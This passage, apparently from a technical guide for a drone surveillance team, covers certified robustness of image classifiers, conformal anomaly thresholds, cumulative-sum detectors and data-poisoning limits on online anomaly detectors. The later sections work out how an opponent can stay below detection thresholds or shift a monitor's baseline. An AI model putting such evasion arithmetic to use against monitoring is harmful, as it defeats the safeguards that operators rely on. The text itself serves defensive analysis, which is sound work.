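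Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 copies on a 2019 graphics card. At that speed, the drone team would need almost 13 days to certify one day's images. The team could certify a test set in advance and use fewer copies in flight, but the program would then abstain more often because the vote was too close. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000, which for the drone team would mean 1,200 or 100 unanswered images a day. An opponent could also force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius.

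The noise also makes images harder to classify. The 2019 classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and 19% at a radius of 2. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification.

### What a radius of 1.16 covers

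A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an opponent changes them all equally, a Euclidean distance of 1.16 allows 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003 each. One grey level in an ordinary image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certificate does not even cover brightening the whole image by one level. The opponent can concentrate the change on fewer pixels, but the changes that worry the drone team are still far outside the radius:

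| Change to the image | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Two mid-grey pixels turned black or white | 1.2 |
| Panel of 120 mid-grey pixels turned black or white | 9.5 |
| Picture shifted by one pixel, if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05 | 19 |
| Snow that brightens half the picture by 0.3 | 82 |

The classifier may still label these images correctly, but the certificate gives no reason to expect it. Adding more noise would not solve the problem, because covering the panel at p = 0.99 would require a σ of about 4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That much noise would leave hardly any of the picture visible.

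### Certificates for patches

The PatchCleanser defence relies on the fact that a patch covers only a small area of the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes its two rounds of masking. The program chooses a set of mask positions such that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. It classifies the image once with each mask and accepts the answer if all the results agree. If they don't, it keeps each mask that gave a minority answer in place and adds every other mask in turn. The program returns a minority answer if that answer stays the same with all of these second masks, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

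To certify a clean image, the program checks that the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks. If it does, no single patch can make the program return a wrong answer. When the first mask hides the patch, every second mask leaves the right answer unchanged, so the program accepts that answer even if it is in the minority. The program rejects a wrong minority answer because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer.

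Zheng and colleagues point out that such a certificate rules out adaptive attacks within its stated limits. The survey gives PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet as 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Certified accuracy depends heavily on training. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), two ordinary classifiers of German traffic signs had certified accuracies of only 1.7% and 4.8% against a 2.4% patch, because they often misclassified masked signs. After training that took the masks into account, the figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images under the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference between the two classifiers, but it is unlikely to explain gains of more than 50 points.

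With 36 masks, the check takes 666 classifications per image, 36 with one mask and 630 with two. For the drone team, vehicle size is a more serious obstacle than computation. Its opponent may use a 2 m panel on a 4.5 m car. Each mask has to be at least as long as the panel, so two masks can hide all but half a metre of the car, which is too little for any classifier to recognise reliably. With a 12 m truck, 8 m would still be visible, so the team might obtain certificates for trucks but not for cars.

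### Certificates for changes of viewpoint

When a camera turns, thousands of pixels change, but one number, the angle, determines all the changes. A geometric certificate covers a range of values for such a number. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certified rotations by sampling many angles. It used smoothing to certify each rotated image against small pixel changes, then proved that the images between neighbouring angles differ by less than the certified amount. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 30.4% for rotations of up to 30° either way. This would suit a drone that turns while its camera looks straight down. It does not cover a tilting camera, which brings the sides of a vehicle into view.

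Proving limits is harder when a camera moves through a real scene. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test called MetaRoom, which uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes. For each small camera movement, the test's designers calculated the lowest and highest value that every pixel could take, and gave these ranges to the verifiers. The best verifiers proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. However, the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 13 metres per second covers in less than a microsecond. The ranges also allow each pixel to vary separately, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

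Another approach places an image generator in front of the network and certifies the two together. One test in the competition does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems. Such a proof can cover visible changes in the scene, but only those the generator can produce. A team could train a generator to add snow, but would then have to show that it resembles real snow.

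### What verifiers can now handle

The verification competition runs every year on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation and case splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six sets show how much the difficulty varies:

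| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Proven | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, simplified networks | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
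| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a proof is depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but there were only 18 problems for it, some of which allowed just a single pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller than those in current products, but the designers had removed the problems that a simple method could prove.

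Certified accuracy remains well below ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained to make certification easier. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the better of two networks got 57% of clean images right and had a certified accuracy of 35%. The best adversarially trained model described earlier got about 94% and 74%, but the 74% measures only resistance to a set of known attacks. At 2/255, a wider network was more accurate than a narrower one on clean images (85% against 84%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60% against 66%), partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images. Across all six networks in this test, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts ran for 1,000 seconds without a result. Those attempts alone took almost 35 days of computing.

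A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a failure without a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the problem set's designers warn that it is poor at exposing faulty verifiers because they had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

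Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. In a cruise-control test, the winner proved 34 of 50 properties and refuted the other 16, while two other tools refuted 17, so at least one property counted as both proven and refuted. This is probably because the rules accept counterexamples that miss by up to 0.0001. A team that relies on a certificate should confirm it with a second verifier and check that it holds for the version of the network that runs on the drone.

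### Whether certificates matter in practice

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate shows an answer is stable, not that it is right. A classifier that answered "background" to every image would always receive a certificate but never find a vehicle. An image the opponent has already altered can also receive one. The certified distance is then the distance back to the right answer, but the certificate does not show this. They add that an opponent who can see the certificates learns how large a change he needs, and that users who hear "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

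The objection about wrong answers applies mainly to certificates issued during use. On a labelled test set, certified accuracy counts only right answers, so a classifier that always answers "background" would score badly. The mismatch between the certified changes and the real ones is harder to answer, and it is decisive for the drone team because a proof about differences of less than one grey level supports no part of its claim about panels and nets.

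*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends such certificates as a minimal requirement for safe use in security-critical settings, and as a way to end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence. The first argument is weak when the opponent cannot make tiny changes to every pixel. The second holds only for the changes that the certificate covers.

The case for certificates is much stronger for small networks that read a few sensors. The sensor's known accuracy can set the limit on input changes, so engineers don't have to guess what an opponent would do. They can also often specify the right behaviour for a whole range of inputs, and a proof then shows that the output is acceptable as well as stable. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, designed the test on component life in this way. Some of its problems allow errors of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 input values.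 Others require the estimated life to stay within a given range whenever the inputs stay within theirs. Seven tools solved all 62 problems.

Testing cannot provide the same evidence. Trying ten values for each of 16 inputs would require 10¹⁶ runs, which would take more than 300 years at a million runs per second and still leave the values in between untested. The 17 counterexamples are also useful, because each gives the developers a specific input on which the network breaks its requirement.

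The drone team could use such a proof for a different component, such as a small network that uses each drone's speed, heading and satellite position to turn it back before it leaves the province. A verifier might prove that the drone turns in time from every starting point, provided the position is accurate to 10 m. The proof would no longer apply if the opponent transmitted false satellite signals that shifted the measured position by a kilometre, so the team would also need a way to detect those signals.

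## Setting an anomaly threshold and knowing what it promises

The drone team needs two anomaly monitors, one for unusual images and one for false satellite signals that shift a drone's measured position. The team can set each monitor's threshold to keep false alarms close to a chosen rate, but how many anomalies the monitor then catches depends on how well its score separates anomalies from normal data.

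### Four kinds of anomaly score

A distance score measures how far an input lies from the normal data. It usually compares features, the numbers that a network computes just before its final answer, rather than pixels. The common Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the normal data's spread in that direction. It fails when the network has no features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. A random dog image scored higher than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. The features of the drone team's detector separate vehicles from background, so an inflatable truck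 may have an entirely normal distance score.

To compute a reconstruction score, the monitor compresses an input to fewer numbers, rebuilds it and measures the error. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) studies a detector of this kind for factory products. The detector divides an image into 1,369 patches, describes each patch with 384 numbers, and keeps only the main directions in which normal patches vary. A patch's error is whatever lies outside those directions, and the image's score is the average of the 14 largest errors. An average over all the patches would hide small defects, since one patch with ten times the normal error would raise it by less than 1%. A reconstruction score can be low for a strange object made of familiar parts and high for a normal but crowded market.

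A likelihood score comes from a generative model, which learns the probability distribution of the normal data. The score should be low for rare inputs, but it can be high for unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that several types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10's own images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler. Ice on the lens removes detail, so a likelihood score might rate an iced image as more likely than a normal one.

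One explanation is that the most likely image need not resemble any image that occurs. Suppose each of an image's 10,000 pixel values is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey, with a standard deviation of one unit. Uniform grey is then the most likely image, but almost every image drawn this way lies between 98 and 102 units from it, so uniform grey practically never appears. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed flagging likelihoods that are either higher or lower than is typical of normal data. The test caught several of the difficult cases, but an unfamiliar image with an ordinary likelihood would still pass.

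A more accurate model of normal data does not always help either. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal values follow a Gaussian distribution around 0 and anomalies follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the correct model, a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal value 86% of the time. With a badly wrong model that centres the normal data far below 0, the figure rises to 92%, because the score then increases with the value, and the anomalies happen to lie at the higher end.

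The simplest method treats low classifier confidence, measured by the top softmax score, as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were often unsure about familiar ImageNet pictures that showed several things, and as confident about unfamiliar striped textures as about familiar images. The Air Force program made the second kind of error when it was 90% confident from an unfamiliar angle.

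### A threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Conformal calibration sets a threshold for any of these scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the rule. The team scores n normal images that played no part in building the monitor. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

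where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 999 and α = 1%, that is the 990th.

Adding the score of a new normal image to the 999 old scores gives 1,000, and the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of the data.

The guarantee does not cover missed anomalies. Random scores would satisfy it, raising alarms on 1% of normal images and 1% of anomalous ones. To support its claim of catching at least 80% of anomalies, the team needs examples of anomalies. The smallest sufficient test has 14 examples, all caught, because a monitor that catches 80% of anomalies would pass it just under 5% of the time (0.8¹⁴). The team should test iced lenses and unfamiliar terrain separately, because a monitor may catch one and miss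 the other.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) object that this may do little to reassure someone who has only one set. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much the true rate varies between sets. With the threshold at the 990th of 999 scores, the rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, or 48 to 170 false alarms a day. It exceeds 1% for 46% of sets.

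The 990th score is therefore too low a threshold for the team to claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. The 995th score is high enough, but it reduces the average false-alarm rate to 0.5% and misses more anomalies. With 9,999 normal scores, the team could make the same claim with an average rate of about 0.84%, so more calibration data would let it set a lower threshold.

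### When new images differ from the calibration images

The argument about equal positions relies on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. Images sampled independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but summer and winter images are not, nor are consecutive frames of a video mixed with frames from another flight.

Thai and Nguyen tested what happens when the assumption fails. They calibrated with four normal images per product, so the lowest possible false-alarm target was 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. After they added artificial noise to the test images, the false-alarm rate was 34.1% on one public collection but stayed below the target on another. A change in conditions can therefore make a threshold too low or too high, and one cannot tell which from the calibration data alone.

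*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) corrects for a known change in the mix of images by weighting the old scores by Q(x)/P(x). The earlier estimates of accuracy used the same weights, and the same limit applies here. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that conformal calibration still works for many processes that produce dependent sensor readings, with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

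A threshold also has to work in new places. Thai and Nguyen calculated how many product categories are needed to certify a threshold for an unseen category with 95% confidence and no assumption about the distribution. Even if the detector raises no false alarms in any tested category, the minimum is 14 categories for a limit of 20%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. Extra images of the same categories do not reduce these numbers. If the drone team treats villages as the categories, the same formula gives 299 villages for a limit of 1%. A team with 15 villages would have to restrict its claim to those villages or justify an assumption about how villages differ.

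### Separate thresholds for separate conditions

Like overall accuracy, an overall false-alarm rate depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose 10% of the drone team's images show snow, and the monitor raises false alarms on 8.2% of those and 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2, or 1%. In a month when 70% of images show snow, it rises to 5.8%, or about 580 false alarms a day. Angelopoulos and Bates solve this by applying the calibration rule separately to each group. Each group needs at least 99 normal scores for a 1% target. Snow also gets a higher threshold, so the monitor catches fewer anomalies in snowy images.

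Ha, Beuster and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic*, measured this trade-off on a factory-style test network that used private 5G. Encryption hid the content of the messages, so the researchers used four classifiers to look for attacks in the size and timing of the traffic. The classifiers were trained on examples of attacks, unlike a monitor trained only on normal data, but setting their thresholds raises the same problem. Harmless events such as a modem restart disturbed the traffic and caused more false alarms. The network's control messages showed when such events occurred, so the researchers raised the threshold only during and shortly after them, for 27% of the test time.

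They chose the higher thresholds on separate validation data, subject to a limit on how much detection could fall. The results for the loosest limit, five percentage points, were:

| Classifier | False alarms, stable network | False alarms, with harmless events | After raising the threshold | Attack windows detected before | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.99% | 7.27% | 4.95% | 74.55% | 5.36 |
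| Random forest | 4.60% | 5.14% | 3.78% | 76.38% | 5.65 |
| Support vector machine | 4.86% | 7.59% | 4.72% | 72.24% | 6.27 |
| XGBoost | 4.95% | 6.73% | 4.47% | 81.39% | 5.91 |

The higher thresholds removed 73% to 81% of the false alarms during the events, but all four classifiers lost more than five points of detection on the test data. Limiting the loss on the validation data therefore did not guarantee the same limit on new data. When the researchers allowed no loss of detection on the validation data, three of the four classifiers kept their old threshold and gained nothing. Even the improved false-alarm rates are high for continuous use. The classifiers made a decision every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day, so the support vector machine, with a rate of 4.72%, would still raise more than 800 false alarms a day.

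The researchers assumed that the control messages were trustworthy and that no attacker triggered the events. Otherwise, an attacker who could restart a modem could raise the threshold before attacking.

### Very low false-alarm rates

A monitor that takes frequent readings needs a much lower false-alarm rate than the drone team's image monitor. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives the example of a 0.1% rate on data sampled every ten seconds, which produces a false alarm about every three hours. If the drone team's position monitor takes a reading every second, a rate of 1 in 100,000 still means almost one false alarm per drone in every 24 hours of flying. Conformal calibration would require at least 99,999 normal scores for this rate, because a new normal score exceeds all n old ones with probability 1/(n + 1).

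Extreme-value fitting needs fewer scores because it extrapolates from the largest ones. The team chooses a high level u and fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which normal scores exceed it. If a share ζ of normal scores exceeds u, the estimated chance that a normal score exceeds a higher threshold t is

ζ × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale of the excesses and ξ determines how slowly large ones become rarer.

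Suppose 200 of 10,000 normal scores exceed u, and the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0.1. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold must be 11.4 above u. If ξ is actually 0.2, this threshold gives about five times as many false alarms as intended. With 200 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.08, so an error of 0.1 would not be unusual. The method gives a usable estimate where conformal calibration gives none, but the estimate depends on the assumed curve, so the team should check it against later flights.

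### Adding up small deviations

False satellite signals can shift a drone's position so gradually that no single reading looks unusual. Suppose the monitor compares the speed from the satellite receiver with the speed from the drone's motion sensors once a second. It scales the difference r so that in normal flight r averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running total,

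S = max(0, S + r − k),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds h. In normal flight, subtracting k keeps pulling the total back towards 0. If the average of r rises above k and stays there, the total climbs. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect.

Suppose false signals raise the average of r from 0 to 1. If readings are independent and normally distributed, the detector with k = 0.5 and h = 10 raises a false alarm about every 39 hours and detects the shift after about 20 seconds on average. A threshold on single readings would have to be 4.34 to give equally rare false alarms, and it would take about 40 minutes to detect the same shift.

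The single-reading threshold is better for large, brief deviations. One isolated reading of 6 exceeds 4.34 immediately, but it adds only 5.5 to the running total, which then declines. The team can run both detectors if it accepts the false alarms of both. The team also needs a second running total for negative shifts. The calculated times do not hold if consecutive readings resemble each other, for example in a long gust of wind, because normal errors then accumulate as well. An opponent who keeps the average shift below k may avoid an alarm altogether.

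Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a related method based on p-values. To calculate an image's p-value, the monitor counts the normal calibration scores at least as high as the image's own, adds 1, and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration scores. Low p-values are therefore suspicious. The monitor keeps a running product that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new image. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so three such images in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If the p-values meet the method's conditions, the chance that normal data will ever push the product to 100 is at most 1%. However, the product shrinks during long normal periods, which delays later alarms unless the monitor restarts regularly. The 1% limit also does not strictly apply if the monitor keeps reusing one fixed calibration set, as the drone team's would.

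### Why most alarms are false

The guarantee limits the share of normal images that cause alarms. People reviewing the alarms care more about the share of alarms that are real, which depends on the base rate, the frequency of anomalies. Suppose the drone team improves its monitor to catch 90% of anomalies, with false alarms on 1% of normal images. On a day with 10 anomalies, it raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% (9/109) of the alarms are real.

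In general, if a share π of images is anomalous and the monitor catches a share d of them, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

With d still at 90%, α would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. Raising d to 100% with α at 1% would increase the share of real alarms to only 9%. Reviewers who find nothing in eleven out of twelve alarms may stop looking carefully, even when they have time to check them all.

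The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly controls the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of m images from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k/m times the permitted share. It then flags the k images with the lowest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried it on a public set of space shuttle data with a permitted share of 20%. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

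The drone team could not easily match that result. To flag ten images out of 10,000 with a permitted share of 20%, the procedure needs ten p-values of 0.0002 or less. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the team would need at least 4,999 calibration scores. The anomalies would also have to score higher than practically every normal image.

### How well current detectors separate the unfamiliar

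Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models this way. When scores were based on the classifier's confidence, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed on average. At these rates, a monitor on the drone team's images would raise about 500 false alarms a day and catch fewer than four of the ten anomalies.

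Larger models help, but slowly. To estimate the best possible result for a given set of features, Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor could not do this because it would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with a very large model trained on images from across the internet, a familiar image outscored an unfamiliar one in more than 5% of pairs on a difficult test, and the existing methods did worse.

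Benchmark results can also understate or overstate a detector's performance. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), which uses a second model to check what an object detector has found, describes an apparent failure on an image that was supposed to contain only unfamiliar objects but clearly showed a bottle, one of the familiar classes. For time series, *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites two studies showing that "point-adjusted" scores overstate the performance of detectors that are close to random. This adjustment counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. A detector that flags 5% of readings at random would get full credit for 99% of attacks that last 100 readings.

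### What no detector can learn

A monitor that learns only from normal data is not guaranteed to catch arbitrary anomalies. Suppose it leaves 99% of normal images unflagged. If nothing limits what anomalies look like, they may all resemble those images and go unflagged too. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems of this general kind, but also shows that their conditions may not hold in practice and identifies situations in which detection can be learned.

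Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learning, where one amount of data is enough for every possible case, from non-uniform learning, where the amount needed may differ from case to case. Several negative results become positive under non-uniform learning, the weaker definition. That definition is harder to use for assurance, though, because a team that does not know which case it faces cannot calculate how much data it needs.

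Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that the usual methods answer the wrong question. A distance score measures whether an input produces unusual features, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier hesitates between the classes it knows. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They reject several common remedies:

- Combining distance and confidence does not help when unfamiliar and familiar inputs produce the same features.
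- Comparing several models shows where they lack training data, but with enough familiar data they will agree even on unfamiliar inputs.
- Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered but familiar ones by more than 10% in their tests.
- An extra class for "anything else" works only if the examples used in training resemble the anomalies that occur later.

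The last point has a partial answer, because some anomalies are predictable. The drone team knows what ice on a lens looks like and can train a detector for it, but it cannot do this for a deception that nobody has yet invented. The objection also matters less if the team uses the score only to raise alarms and measures the detection rate for each known kind of anomaly. A high score then need not mean "unfamiliar", but the team can make no claim about kinds it has not tested.

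Another option is to predict when the component will be wrong, rather than when its input is unfamiliar. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for object detectors that may miss a pedestrian, by comparing the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a large general-purpose model. Such a monitor might raise an alarm for the truck under a net but not for the wedding procession, which the vehicle detector handles well. The monitor needs its own tests, because methods designed to find unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at predicting failures, according to research cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026). The team can still use the conformal rule to set the monitor's threshold if it calibrates the threshold on images that the detector got right. The guarantee then limits alarms on such images, but the team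 still has to measure how many of the detector's errors the monitor misses.

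## Attacks that stay below the threshold or move it

An opponent who knows the threshold of one of the drone team's monitors can keep his interference small enough to stay below it. If he can also influence the data the team uses to rebuild a monitor, he can change what the monitor treats as normal or raise its threshold. The team therefore needs to know how much he can achieve before anyone notices.

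### Staying below a cumulative-sum detector

The position monitor's running total S grows every second by the scaled speed difference r minus the allowance k, but never falls below 0. If S starts at 0 and never exceeds h, the values of r over T seconds add up to at most

kT + h.

This is because, after T steps, S is at least the sum of r so far, minus kT. With k = 0.2 and h = 1, for example, an opponent who keeps S at or below h can accumulate a total r of at most 21 over 100 steps.

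The drone team uses k = 0.5 and h = 10. Suppose a difference r of 1 shifts the measured position by 0.1 m every second. The opponent can then shift it by up to 10 m in three minutes and 181 m in an hour without triggering an alarm. The proof that a drone turns back in time assumed a position accurate to 10 m, so three minutes of false signals could invalidate the proof. He would need more than five and a half hours to shift the measured position by a kilometre. With the single-reading threshold of 4.34, he would need 23 seconds for 10 m and 38 minutes for a kilometre.

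These figures are for an attacker who controls r exactly. In practice he cannot predict the noise in the drone's motion sensors, so he has to leave a margin.

The team can tighten the limit by halving k to 0.25. It would have to raise h to about 18.4 to keep false alarms equally rare, assuming independent, normally distributed readings. The opponent would then need almost five and a half minutes to shift the position by 10 m, but the monitor would take about 25 seconds instead of 20 to detect a sudden shift of 1. An independent position check is a better remedy. If the drone recognises a known landmark every three minutes and corrects its position, the error cannot keep growing.

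### Manipulations that the detector cannot see

The limit covers only errors that affect r. If false signals are already present when the receiver starts up, they can make it report a position that is always one kilometre from the drone's true position, without changing the measured speed. Then r stays near 0 and the total never grows.

Systems that combine several sensors often have such blind spots. Suppose a monitor checks only that two thermometers agree, and a controller uses their average. An opponent who controls both thermometers can raise each reading by 10 degrees, which raises the average by 10 degrees but leaves the difference between the readings unchanged.

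Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, propose a score for this weakness. For any group of sensors that an opponent might control, it is

Γ = the minimum of ‖Jb‖ over all manipulations b with u · b = 1.

u describes how strongly each manipulation affects the decision that matters, and J describes how the detector responds to it. Γ is therefore the least evidence an opponent has to reveal to cause one unit of harm. In the thermometer example, Γ is 0. The formula uses a linear approximation, so it is reliable only for small manipulations.

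They tested the score on data from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels, where models estimated the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump. One detector raised false alarms on 3.18% of normal data and caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But for 64.7% of the combinations of a model and one to four channels, an opponent could change the model's estimate while leaving the detector's output unchanged to a first approximation. A detector's success against random faults is therefore weak evidence that it will catch an opponent who chooses which sensors to alter and how.

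The score can also help a team decide which sensors to examine first. Chebolu and colleagues prepared 680 test cases, in 94 of which a real attack could make a model report a healthier condition than the true one without raising an alarm. Ten checks in order of Γ found a median of four such failures, while ten in random order found none. A simpler ranking that used only the effect on the model also found four, but Γ also shows which manipulations the detector barely registers, so the team knows what to add. In a second test, on farm data with five sources, six of the 31 possible groups of sources had harmful blind spots. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced that number to two, and a further check on planted area removed the rest.

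### Moving a running average

An opponent who stays below the threshold can make only small changes. He can get around this limit if the monitor learns from the data it checks, because each accepted input slightly changes what the monitor will accept next.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an opponent can shift the region that a simple detector accepts. The detector stores the average of n normal inputs and raises an alarm for any input farther than a fixed radius from that average. The opponent wants it to accept one particular input that lies outside the radius. He knows the detector and its data, but he can only add inputs, and the detector learns only from those it accepts. His best strategy is to place each new input exactly at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of his target. This moves the average, and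 the accepted region with it, towards the target. The displacement D is the distance the average has moved, measured in radii. To hide an input that lies 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, he needs D = 0.18.

How quickly D grows depends on what the detector does with old data. If it keeps everything, each new input has less weight than the last. The k-th added input moves the average by 1/(n + k) radii, so after i inputs

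D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If the detector keeps a fixed number n of inputs and discards an old one for each new one, every added input moves the average by 1/n radii, so D = i/n after i inputs. This is exact if the detector removes a value equal to the current average, and holds on average if it discards inputs at random. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored input most similar to the new one, which preserves more variety, but D still grew in proportion to i.

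Both results assume that the opponent supplies all the new data. If he supplies only a share ν, honest inputs pull the average back. An input from him moves it forward by 1/n radii. An honest input comes on average from the original centre, so it moves the average back by D/n. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, and the expected displacement never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν),

however long he continues. For a detector with n = 1,000, the results are:

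| Displacement needed | Inputs needed, all data kept | Inputs needed, fixed window | Share needed, if honest data continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | About 197 | 180 | 15.3% |
| 2 radii | About 6,389 | 2,000 | 66.7% |

Keeping all the data makes little difference to the attacker's work when the target is just outside the accepted region, but more than triples it when the target is distant. Limiting the attacker's share of the data is a stronger protection because the attacker can't overcome it by prolonging the attack.

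The 66.7% figure is too optimistic because the formula assumes that the detector always accepts honest inputs. Once the average has moved by two radii, honest inputs lie outside the accepted region, so the detector rejects them and they stop pulling the average back. An opponent could therefore move the average that far with a smaller share of the inputs. The 15.3% figure is more reliable because a small displacement excludes few honest inputs.

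The drone team rebuilds its image baseline once a month instead of after every image, but the limit is the same. If a share ν of the images lie at the edge of the old accepted region, the average has moved by ν radii after the first month and ν + ν² after the second, and it approaches ν/(1 − ν). Under the team's adversary model, the opponent's objects can appear in 1% of images, which would move the average by at most about 0.01 radii.

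That low limit depends on using a single baseline for all images. Suppose the team builds a separate baseline for snow, and only 500 of the 10,000 daily images show snow. The opponent can use snow scenes for all 100 of his daily images. He then supplies 20% of the snow baseline, and the limit rises to 0.25 radii. He reaches 0.20 radii after the first rebuild and 0.24 after the second. Separate baselines help the monitor handle different conditions, but they also let an opponent concentrate his images in one baseline.

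### Tests on web and network traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formula on real requests to a web server and on 20 types of attack from a standard testing toolkit. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so by the formula an opponent would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. In simulations of the most distant attack, whose predicted limit was 15.2%, poisoning succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. These results closely match the prediction, but they cover only one attack on one simple detector.

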